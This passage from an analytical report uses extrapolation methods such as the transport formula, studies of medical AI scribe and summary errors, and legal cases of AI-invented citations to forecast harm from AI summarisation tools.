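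Steel replies that the forecaster needs to compare only the steps where the source and the target are most likely to differ. This method is called comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxin, a group of poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to cause cancer in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude, without tracing every step of the disease in people, that rats were the better guide to humans.

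The most useful step to compare is a bottleneck late in the process, which any effect must pass through. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out the reasoning. If a change in the cause still reaches the bottleneck in the target, then any differences further upstream have not stopped it. (Khosrowi also notes that another philosopher, Reiss, has questioned whether the aflatoxin research really escaped the circle.)

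For AI summaries, the approved record is a bottleneck of this kind. Any invented sentence that the reviewer misses ends up there, whatever caused the error or the oversight. A firm could compare 100 approved records with their recordings to learn whether errors of the kind seen in medicine get through, without working out why. The extrapolation would still be useful because the firm would have to borrow estimates for the later steps, such as how often a client acts on the advice.

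The method works less well before anyone has bought the tool. People had long been eating aflatoxin, and the researchers wanted to know whether it explained cancers that had already occurred. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor its effect has yet appeared in the target. His example is a plan to hand out mosquito nets. Nets reduce malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has had a free net, there are no records of how people use them. Similarly, a firm without a scribe has no approved AI summaries to sample.

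Khosrowi suggests testing the parts separately and asking people who know the place. Researchers can try the insecticide on local mosquitoes before distributing any nets, and residents may be able to say what they would do with one. A firm could run the scribe on a few mock interviews, or plant mistakes in trainees' ordinary notes and see how many the partners catch. It could also ask the partners how carefully they would check an AI draft, but Khosrowi warns that people may be overconfident about following procedures. The people who underestimated how much AI summaries of reviews had influenced them would not have been reliable sources on this question.

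A new tool can also change the conditions that the forecaster has just checked. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. At first everyone gained. But two crops left little time between harvests, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring labourers. Wages fell, and landowners cut back on the feasts and bonuses that had kept their workers loyal. Similarly, an office where every lawyer takes notes by hand may seem well protected against a bad summary from an AI scribe, but if the scribe works well, the lawyers have good reason to stop taking notes. A survey of the office in the month before it bought the scribe would record note-taking as a safeguard, even though the purchase could end it.

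### The transport formula

Khosrowi distinguishes three ways two populations can differ. They can contain different mixes of people or cases, a factor can have a stronger effect in one than in the other, or the causal path can exist in only one of them. A different mix is the easiest to handle, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the formula for a simple case.

They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment affects people in each age group. Someone wants to know what the treatment would do in New York, where the average age is higher. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then:

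**P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)**

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The treatment, or the level of it that people receive | Receiving the treatment |
| y | The outcome | Recovery, for instance |
| z | A characteristic that differs between the two populations | Age group |
| P | A probability in the source | Los Angeles |
| P∗ | A probability in the target | New York |
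| \| | "Given" | |
| do(x) | Someone sets the treatment to x, rather than merely observing who chose it | The trial assigns the treatment |
| P(y \| do(x), z) | The probability of the outcome under the treatment, within one group of the source | Recovery among treated people of one age in Los Angeles |
| P∗(z) | The share of the target that belongs to the group | The share of New Yorkers of that age |
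| Σz | Add up the results for every value of z | Add up all the age groups |
| P∗(y \| do(x)) | The answer: the probability of the outcome in the target if everyone there received the treatment | Recovery in New York |

The formula multiplies the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products.

The invented office with simple and complicated meetings shows how this works for a failure. Here x is the use of the AI tool, y is a harmful decision and z is the type of meeting. There, 0.05% of the summaries of simple meetings led to a harmful decision, compared with 1.35% for complicated ones. Suppose a second office knows only its own mix of meetings, which is 20% simple and 80% complicated. Applying the first office's rates to that mix gives 0.05% × 0.2 + 1.35% × 0.8 = 1.09%, or about 11 harmful decisions per 1,000 summaries,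 compared with about seven in the first office.

The formula depends on results within each group being the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how it can go wrong when z only stands in for something else. Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error. An office could make the same mistake by adjusting for meeting length, because an hour with a lawyer may be an hour of complicated facts, while a social worker's hour with a family may include a good deal of ordinary conversation.

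The formula also fails when the treatment changes z. A drug may alter a marker in the blood, such as cholesterol, that affects the disease. For one such case, Pearl and Bareinboim derive a different formula, which weights each result by how common that level of the marker is among treated people in the target. Offices could easily have this problem. If staff like the scribe and start using it for harder meetings, the mix of meetings they counted before buying it will be out of date.

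The data alone can't show which formula is correct, because the same data can fit more than one causal explanation. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore use diagrams in which arrows show what affects what and extra markers show which mechanisms might differ between the two populations. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a complete method for determining from such a diagram whether a result can be transported and, if so, by what formula. But someone has to draw the diagram first. If a forecaster suspects that every mechanism differs between medicine and law, they have to mark them all, and then the medical results can't contribute anything.

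### One path at two rates

Reweighting the mix doesn't help if reviewers in the second field are worse at catching errors in the same type of meeting. The table compares the original invented office with one in another field. Both use the same tool and handle equally sensitive decisions, but in the second office reviewers have less time and clients have fewer other sources of information.

| | First field | Second field |
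|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a material error | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Missed in review | 50 (50%) | 90 (90%) |
| Relied on | 20 (40%) | 72 (80%) |
| Decisions changed for the worse | 5 (25%) | 18 (25%) |

Someone who applied the first field's failure path to the second would predict every step correctly, but if they also carried over the number of harmful decisions, they would expect five and get 18. The tool makes the same number of errors in both offices. The difference comes entirely from the people who check and use the summaries, so a vendor's accuracy figures wouldn't show it.

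The second office could cut its harmful decisions from 18 to 10 if its reviewers missed only 50% of errors, or to 9 if it reduced reliance to 40%. Both changes together would cut them to 5.

In a third office, staff might have to check the recording before every decision. If they always did, nobody would rely on the summary alone, and the path to harm would stop there even with 90 uncorrected errors in the files. Those errors would remain a hazard, because a later reader might not have the recording. But a forecaster who knew the path but had not asked about this rule would have predicted harm that did not occur.

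### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist is a useful precedent because surgeons borrowed the idea from aviation and then measured the results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item list in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff went through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed details such as the patient's identity, allergies and whether the patient had received antibiotics in time.

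The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at every hospital, but by very different amounts, from 21.4% to 5.5% at one and from 10.1% to 9.7% at another.

Other places have had less success. A 2014 study of Ontario hospitals by Urbach and colleagues found no significant gain. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* puts the fall in deaths in Ontario at 8.5%, and reports a 62% reduction with the version of the checklist it studied. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% but the overall infection rate barely changed. The same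 remedy can therefore have quite different effects on different kinds of operation within one study.

The results may have been disappointing because hospitals adopted the checklist without the leadership and training that had made it work. Haynes and colleagues required each hospital to have a local leader for the project and the support of its management, and they trained the staff. After the study appeared, the UK and Canada made checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. It is much easier for a government to require a checklist than to require a surgical team to pause and listen. The Colorado researchers watched operations and found that compliance fell short and differed between specialties.

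Hospitals that already took most of the precautions may also have had less to gain. In the eight-hospital study, the hospital where complications fell most gave antibiotics correctly to 29.8% of patients before the list arrived and 96.2% afterwards. In high-income countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But prior good practice can't fully explain the results. At one hospital in a high-income country, staff took all six safety measures the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the list arrived, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

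A third possibility is that the original study overstated the benefit. It compared hospitals with themselves at an earlier date, without a control group, and people may perform better when they know someone is studying them. The researchers found that the result held whether or not an observer was in the room, but they could not rule out this effect.

Haynes and colleagues said that the exact mechanism was unclear and probably had several parts. This made the checklist hard to transfer well, because a hospital could copy the 19 items but had no sure way of knowing what else to copy. If they had known that most of the benefit came from, say, moving antibiotics into the operating room, other hospitals could have checked where they gave theirs.

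The surgical checklist is a limited precedent for forecasting AI harm, because surgeons borrowed a remedy from aviation and not a failure analysis. (Hospitals also adopted failure mode and effects analysis from aerospace, but that is a method for finding failures.) A checklist can help surgeons even if they forget things for different reasons from pilots, and its failure in one hospital doesn't show that the two professions fail differently. A hospital also has to appoint a leader, train its staff and keep them interested to benefit from a checklist, whereas office reviewers can start skimming AI summaries on a busy afternoon without anyone arranging it.

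## Testing the pattern in medicine

To forecast harmful decisions, we need to know how often AI summaries contain a material error, how often reviewers miss it, how often someone relies on it and how often that makes a decision worse. Medical researchers have measured the error rate many times and the rate of missed errors occasionally, but they have hardly measured the last two. Their results can't show that the failure pattern predicts harms in a new field, because the pattern came from a medical case. But forecasters in other fields might be able to use the numbers.

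Even low rates matter when so many hospitals use AI scribes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals with records software from Epic, a large supplier, had adopted these tools.

### Errors per sentence and per note

The lowest error rates come from counting sentences. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians label 12,999 sentences from 450 AI-drafted notes. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were fabricated, and they rated 44% of those fabrications as major. The omission rate was 3.45%. (An omitted sentence isn't in the note, so researchers have to count omissions against the source, and adding the two percentages together would be meaningless.)

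All seven authors work for Tortus AI, a London AI scribe company with a commercial interest in a low error rate. The study also compared successive versions of a drafting system, so 1.47% is an average across experiments, not the error rate of a finished product.

A rate of 1.47% sounds like one bad note in 68, but doctors file whole notes, and these averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being fabricated, the share of notes with at least one fabrication would be:

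**1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%**

The same calculation for major fabrications gives about 17%. The real shares are probably lower, because one muddled conversation can produce several fabrications in the same note. They are still likely to be many times the per-sentence rate, and longer notes give the tool more chances to make errors.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, counted errors by note instead. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts it produced for them. They found invented content in 11.5% of the drafts and omissions in 18%. Another 9.3% contained something people had said but the tool had wrongly included or attributed. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

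The doctors thought 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious. The true number could be higher, because the doctors could report only the errors they noticed. In their audit, Fox and colleagues searched much more aggressively and found failures in nearly a third of notes.

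### Why the rates differ

Hospitals also use AI to summarise patients' existing records, with higher reported error rates. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint on an Epic tool in a seven-hospital system. Another AI system split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. The average summary had about 60 units, about seven of which were flagged.

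This is eight times the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Their study counted sentences, each of which can contain several of the factual units counted here. A record also combines documents written by many people over years, which may make it harder to summarise than one conversation. And software rather than clinicians did most of the counting for the Epic tool. The software agreed with doctors on 96.95% of units in a validation test, but that test covered only five summaries. Even if the figure holds generally, the true error rate would be nearer 9% than 12% if every disagreement were a false alarm.

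In other studies of record summaries, omissions are the main problem. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries. Forty-six comments mentioned missing information, and only five mentioned hallucinated or erroneous information. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes mentioned this. One of the five errors was a distortion rather than a fabrication. The patient did have a narrowed heart valve, but the summary called it moderate when a cardiology note had called it "severe".

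These comments show what the doctors noticed and chose to write about, so they don't give an error rate. Some omissions came from a limit that newer models don't share. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Twenty-seven comments concerned such limits. However, the model also left out facts from notes it had processed.

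Older results can also mislead because of how the test was set up. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested a later GPT-4 version from 2023 on 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. But the researchers used notes with private details removed, and the model sometimes filled the gaps. This accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers categorised, including the most serious one, in which the model wrote that a patient with a migraine had vertigo "likely due to a stroke". A doctor using the tool on a complete record would not have had this problem.

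A more recent pilot found far fewer hallucinations. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a tool that emailed draft summaries to 11 hospital doctors every morning for ten weeks in 2025. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Better models probably explain part of the improvement since GPT-4, but busy doctors giving feedback on summaries for their own patients may also find fewer errors than reviewers who check every section against the source.

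| Study | What the tool summarised | Unit counted | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultations | Sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Clinic visits | Note | 11.5% | 18% |
| Stanford | Hospital stays | Summary | 2% | 25% |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency notes | Summary | 42% | 47% |
| Yesil Science | Patient records | Factual unit | 11.79% | No figure |

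The fabrication rates per note or summary range from 2% to 42%, so a law firm that used one of them to predict its own rate would be guessing. But every study in the table that counted both kinds of error found more omissions than fabrications, across different models, hospitals and tasks. A forecaster could more reasonably expect this pattern than any of the percentages to recur in another profession, though researchers there may have different ideas about what a summary should include.

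### What doctors catch and miss

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an October preprint, reports a trial that measured which errors remain after a doctor's check. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to one of two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, an open-weight language model (one whose developer lets others download it) running on the hospital's own computers drafted the documents, and clinicians reviewed them. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

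The trial mainly tested whether families understood the documents. The difference between the groups was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10) on a measure of how well families' understanding matched the record. The AI drafts therefore made no detectable difference, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest one.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but how much they caught depended on the kind of error:

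| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that nothing in the record supported | 22 | 18 | 4 (18%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 (73%) |

The researchers did not rate any discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential.

The unsupported additions were fabrications, and a clinician who has just seen the child may well question an unfamiliar claim. The wrongly expanded abbreviations were distortions of something the clinician had probably written or read many times. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a doctor who already knows which meaning applies may not notice the wrong one. The child's parents, or a doctor at another hospital, may believe the wrong expansion because they have only the text to rely on.

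This result is similar to that of the red car experiment, in which people accepted a plausible change to a detail they had seen themselves. There were only 22 errors of each kind, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 18% and 73% unless a few clinicians or drafts account for most of the misses.

The clinicians missed 20 of the 44 errors, or 45%, but that average would be a poor estimate for another office. The transport formula gives a better one if z stands for the kind of error. Suppose 80% of the errors in another office's drafts are unsupported additions and 20% are wrong expansions, and its reviewers are as good as these clinicians at catching each kind. Those reviewers would miss 29% of the errors. If the proportions were reversed, they would miss 62%. The office would therefore need to know the mix of errors its tool makes before it could use the trial's results.

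Neither category covers omissions, which were the most common error in the other studies. Doctors at the University of California, Davis reported 64 drafts with omissions, so they can catch at least some of them. But nobody there counted the omissions that doctors missed, so we don't have a miss rate.

Hospitals can easily count edits, but the count is a poor substitute for a miss rate. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts and still left most of the wrong expansions in place. At the University of California, Davis, doctors left 143 of 960 notes unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, while others may have gone into the record unread. The average share of words edited ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A doctor who rewrites for style will look more careful on this measure than one who reads every line and corrects a single wrong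 dose. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the final records, which would show the errors that remain.

### Comparison with notes that people write

Doctors made mistakes in their records long before AI. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* points to more than 15 years of research showing that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete or late. If a forecaster counts every error in an AI summary as harm from AI, the forecast will include errors that would have happened anyway. The quantity to predict is the difference:

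**Added harm = harm with the tool − harm without it**

Suppose a clinic expects its AI summaries to lead to five harmful decisions a year. If the doctors' own summaries would have led to four, the tool adds one. If they would have led to seven, the tool prevents two, and banning it would leave patients worse off. The clinic can use the total number of errors to schedule checking, but not to judge whether it should have bought the tool.

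*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the baseline can matter. Seven British general practitioners invented 70 patient records. For each record, GPT-4 and one of the doctors wrote a summary, and three other doctors from the group rated the pair without being told which was which. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors'. Someone who saw only the AI figure would conclude that the tool had introduced 11 inaccuracies, when the doctors had done no better. The raters also thought the AI summaries were less likely to omit important information, but gave the doctors' summaries a slightly higher overall score, 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00.

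The AI's summaries were as accurate as the doctors', but the errors weren't necessarily the same. One AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. But the patient had tolerated the first dose well, and the relevant blood test had not yet taken place. The raters called this a hallucination, a label they gave to none of the doctors' mistakes. About 90% of the time, they could tell whether the AI or a doctor had written a summary, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

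Doctors don't normally write such summaries before an appointment. Reading each record took them a median of seven minutes, most of a standard ten-minute appointment in British general practice. Without an AI summary, a doctor may therefore only glance at the last entry, in which case the baseline is worse than the 12 inaccuracies suggest.

Comparisons using real patients' records have had conflicting results on whether AI or clinicians write better summaries. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with AI summaries and half with the clinicians' originals. Twelve doctors who didn't know which were which approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. But in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three evaluators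 scored summaries for 20 paediatric orthopaedic patients, and the human ones averaged 5.2, compared with 4.5 for the AI ones.

Two American studies suggest that AI may change the kind of error in hospital summaries more than their overall quality. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), whose team included staff from Epic, found that AI summaries of hospital stays needed less editing than doctors' summaries but contained more confabulations (made-up content). *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI and physicians' summaries of 100 hospital stays. Healthcare Innovation reports that the reviewers had no overall preference, but the AI versions were more likely to contain errors. A hospital could therefore see fewer incomplete summaries but more invented facts, and the net effect on harm would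 depend on which did more damage.

Average scores can also hide a few very bad summaries. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Total scores did not differ, and correctness was similar. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine use but only 85.3% of the AI ones, and they both rejected nine of the AI summaries. Most harm would probably come from summaries like those nine, which barely affect an average across 292.

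Most of these comparisons used AI text that nobody had edited, whereas a hospital would normally file the edited version. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested both at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen doctors wrote documents for six invented eye patients, either alone or by editing AI drafts. An evaluator who didn't know how each document had been produced scored it out of 10:

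| | AI draft, unedited | Doctor alone | AI draft, edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Discharge referral | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The unedited drafts were worse than the doctors' own work, and the edited drafts were better. A forecaster who measured only the unedited drafts would have predicted that the tool would lower quality, but it seems to have raised quality. The evidence is modest, because only one person scored each case and, in the main analysis, the advantage over doctors working alone was statistically significant only for the referrals. The hospital's eye department had also helped to develop the tool.

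Editing doesn't improve every aspect of an AI draft. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote notes for 50 patients by hand and also edited AI drafts for the same patients. The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for correctness (4.38 out of 5 compared with 4.20) and completeness (4.23 compared with 4.03). But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the doctors had apparently removed some useful information. The failure pattern covers reviewers who catch or miss errors, but not reviewers who introduce them.

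### Causes in the workplace

In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) looked into why doctors approve bad notes, which error rates don't explain. They analysed 2,267 passages that AI scribe users wrote on Reddit between 2023 and 2025, taken from 162 discussions in four communities for clinicians.

The users described problems that a more accurate model would only partly solve. Some scribes forced every visit into a rigid template. Others didn't connect properly to the clinic's records system, so staff had to copy and paste. Clinics were under pressure over billing, and doctors had little time between patients and differed in how they checked the notes. According to the study, these conditions affect whether someone corrects an error or lets it into the record.

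Rigid templates may help explain errors such as the invented physical examination that Fox and colleagues found. Billing could also encourage unsupported content, because a clinic that has to justify its charges from the notes has a reason to prefer fuller notes, and its doctors have less reason to delete a plausible extra line.

The study can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words such as "error", "wrong" and "hallucination", so they were bound to find complaints. Reddit users are also anonymous, and people with unusually good or bad experiences are more likely to post. The accounts are still useful as a list of possible support conditions. A forecaster studying another profession can check whether its offices use rigid templates or leave no time between appointments, rather than assume they do because clinics do.

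### From uncorrected errors to patient harm

The early steps of the pattern match the medical evidence well. AI drafts contain fabrications, omissions and distortions, and clinicians approve some of them. Doctors also adopt the drafts readily, as *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports from a pilot study in a Dutch hospital. The Stanford doctors used their summaries even though they were free to ignore them.

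There is less direct evidence about reuse. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, found that language models tend to accept a false medical claim if it appears in a realistic clinical note. A tool that summarises old records could therefore repeat an error that an earlier tool or doctor made. The researchers did not follow an error through a real patient's file.

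The pattern also missed two problems. It begins with a source and a summary, and ignores how the tool chooses the source. The Epic tool in the seven-hospital study used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Medical records are repetitive, so the other 94% may often have added little. But if an allergy appeared only in an unused note, a reviewer who compared the summary with its sources would not find the omission. The second problem was inconsistency. When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so two doctors could read different accounts of the same patient on the same day.

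Clinicians may also rely on the tool less than the pattern assumes. Only 45.9% of surveyed clinicians at those hospitals felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. The experiment with summaries of product reviews showed that stated trust is an imperfect guide to behavior, but the survey doesn't support the idea that doctors accept everything they read.

A summary can also prevent a mistake. April Liang, a Stanford doctor and co-author of the pilot study, described a summary that drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which wasn't the reason for the hospital stay but which the patient's family doctor needed to know about. The pattern covers only errors, so it leaves out cases like this.

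Evidence of actual harm to patients is very limited. In most studies, doctors judge what harm an error could cause. The emergency doctor who rated GPT-4's errors for Williams and colleagues gave them an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, where 7 meant potential for death, and only three errors scored 4 or more. Such judgements can differ widely. In the Stanford pilot, one summary recorded a patient's switch to antibiotic tablets but left out that the treatment course was complete and that the tablets were to prevent a different infection. A doctor thought the summary was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided it posed no risk.

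Hospitals have often measured things other than patient outcomes. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review which found that health systems measured user satisfaction but neglected patient safety. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* found even less evidence about outcomes for tools that summarise existing records than for scribes. The paediatric trial did not measure children's health after they went home.

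The trial found no seriously consequential discrepancies, which is reassuring, but only 58 of its records involved AI. A true rate as high as 5% could still produce none in a sample that small. If the rate were one in 1,000, a sample of 58 would contain none about 94% of the time. At that same rate, we would expect seven or eight among the 7,545 notes that 31 doctors produced in two months at the University of California, Davis.

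## Testing the pattern in law

Law's best-known AI failure is the invented citation. A lawyer asks a chatbot for past cases that support an argument, and the chatbot supplies some that no court ever decided. This resembles the failure pattern from medicine, because somebody uses fluent AI text without checking it properly. But a medical AI scribe summarizes a conversation that took place, while a chatbot asked to find supporting cases or statutes may be working from no document at all. Courts have produced plenty of evidence about invented citations and very little about inaccurate summaries, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the evidence about invented citations also applies to summaries.

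### Invented citations and inaccurate summaries

The two failures start differently and share most of the later steps:

| | Invented citation | Inaccurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's task | Find a case that supports a point | Condense a meeting or a document |
| Usual error | Fabrication | Fabrication, omission or distortion |
| How to check | Look the case up | Compare the summary with the whole source |
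| Who can check | The author, the opponent and the judge | Only people who have the source |
| Where the text goes | Mostly into arguments to a court | Advice letters, witness statements, case files, a judge's notes |

Some errors fall between the two. *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* (Cook, 2026) describes an Ontario lawyer who quoted a passage from a real Court of Appeal decision, but neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge could find the passage in it. The lawyer admitted that he had not read his cases to check them. Finding this error required reading the decision, as checking a summary would, because looking up the name would only have shown that the decision existed.

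Judges have made similar mistakes. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes, allegations nobody had made and misstated case outcomes. A ruling that misstates the outcome of a real case contains a distortion, as a bad summary of it would.

### What Mata v. Avianca could have predicted

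In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a document citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and another had signed the document without checking it. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and when the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed more text written by ChatGPT. That June the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and dismissed the claim because the passenger had brought it too late. Torys' *Is AI judging me?*, a law firm's guide to AI in the courts, reports the judge's view that lawyers may use AI but must make sure that their filings are accurate, and that invented cases waste the opponent's money and the court's time.

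An analyst who knew only this case could have made several predictions:

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| Other lawyers will file invented cases | Correct, in several countries |
| Lawyers will sign work that someone else did and nobody checked | Correct |
| The opponent will find the error | Often correct, but some errors lasted for months |
| Those responsible will be lawyers in private practice | Incomplete: most known British cases involve people without lawyers, and prosecutors and judges have made the same mistake |
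| Fines and publicity will make the failure rare | Wrong |

Nobody committed to this list in 2023, so its correct entries deserve less credit than they would in a real forecast. The first entry claims only that the failure can happen again.

The second prediction is more specific, and it came true in ways that the New York case did not suggest. *Lawyers warned over use of AI after fake case law cited* (Booth, 2025) reports that 18 of the 45 cases cited in an £89m claim against Qatar National Bank were fictitious. The client had done the research with AI tools and other sources, and his solicitor relied on it. In the Canadian case *Reddy v Saroya*, the lawyer had paid a third party to draft his written argument. An analyst would have covered both cases with a general description such as "the person who signs did not do the research", but would have missed them with one as narrow as "a junior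 lawyer uses ChatGPT".

*Mata v. Avianca* could not support any prediction about rates, because one case does not show how many lawyers used ChatGPT that spring and checked its answers.

### The record in late 2026

In February 2025, Matthew Lee, a London barrister, knew of two or three British cases involving AI hallucinations. By 28 October 2026, his tracker had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He had expected better technology to largely solve the problem by then.

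The entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed errors. Lee warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI, acted dishonestly or committed misconduct, and that the total counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a narrower count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

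Both counts probably miss many cases. *Прецедент, якого не існує*, in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026), reports Lee's view that the known cases may be only a small part of the total, because many lower courts don't publish their decisions. Damien Charlotin's international database covers only decisions in which a court dealt with AI-generated errors, so it leaves out filings where nobody noticed them.

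People representing themselves account for 64% of Lee's entries. This group includes lawyers acting for themselves and companies without a lawyer. Lawyers or law-firm teams account for 18%, and the other 18% are mixed or unclear. Lee says the figures can't establish that lawyers are more careful. If people representing themselves also filed 64% of all AI-assisted documents, the two groups could be making mistakes at about the same rate.

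The two groups do face different conditions. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, points out that people without lawyers have no professional duty to verify AI output, no training in spotting a fabricated case and no insurer. If the tool is wrong, they may lose a home or custody of their children. In the pattern's terms, their review is more likely to be missing, and nobody else protects them from the consequences.

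People who represent themselves may also have a worse alternative to using AI. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) reports that one Ontario judge finds they present their cases better with its help. Someone who would otherwise have filed an incoherent argument may gain more from a clear one than they lose from a false citation, and a count of false citations doesn't measure that gain.

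### A prosecutor's invented precedent

A case from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, comes closer to the medical pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the CPS had charged a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue. Her written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 appeal judgment that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

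The boy's lawyers could not check the citation until the CPS sent them the record on 7 October, more than five months after the prosecutor wrote it. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the invented case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier. On 29 October, in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome.

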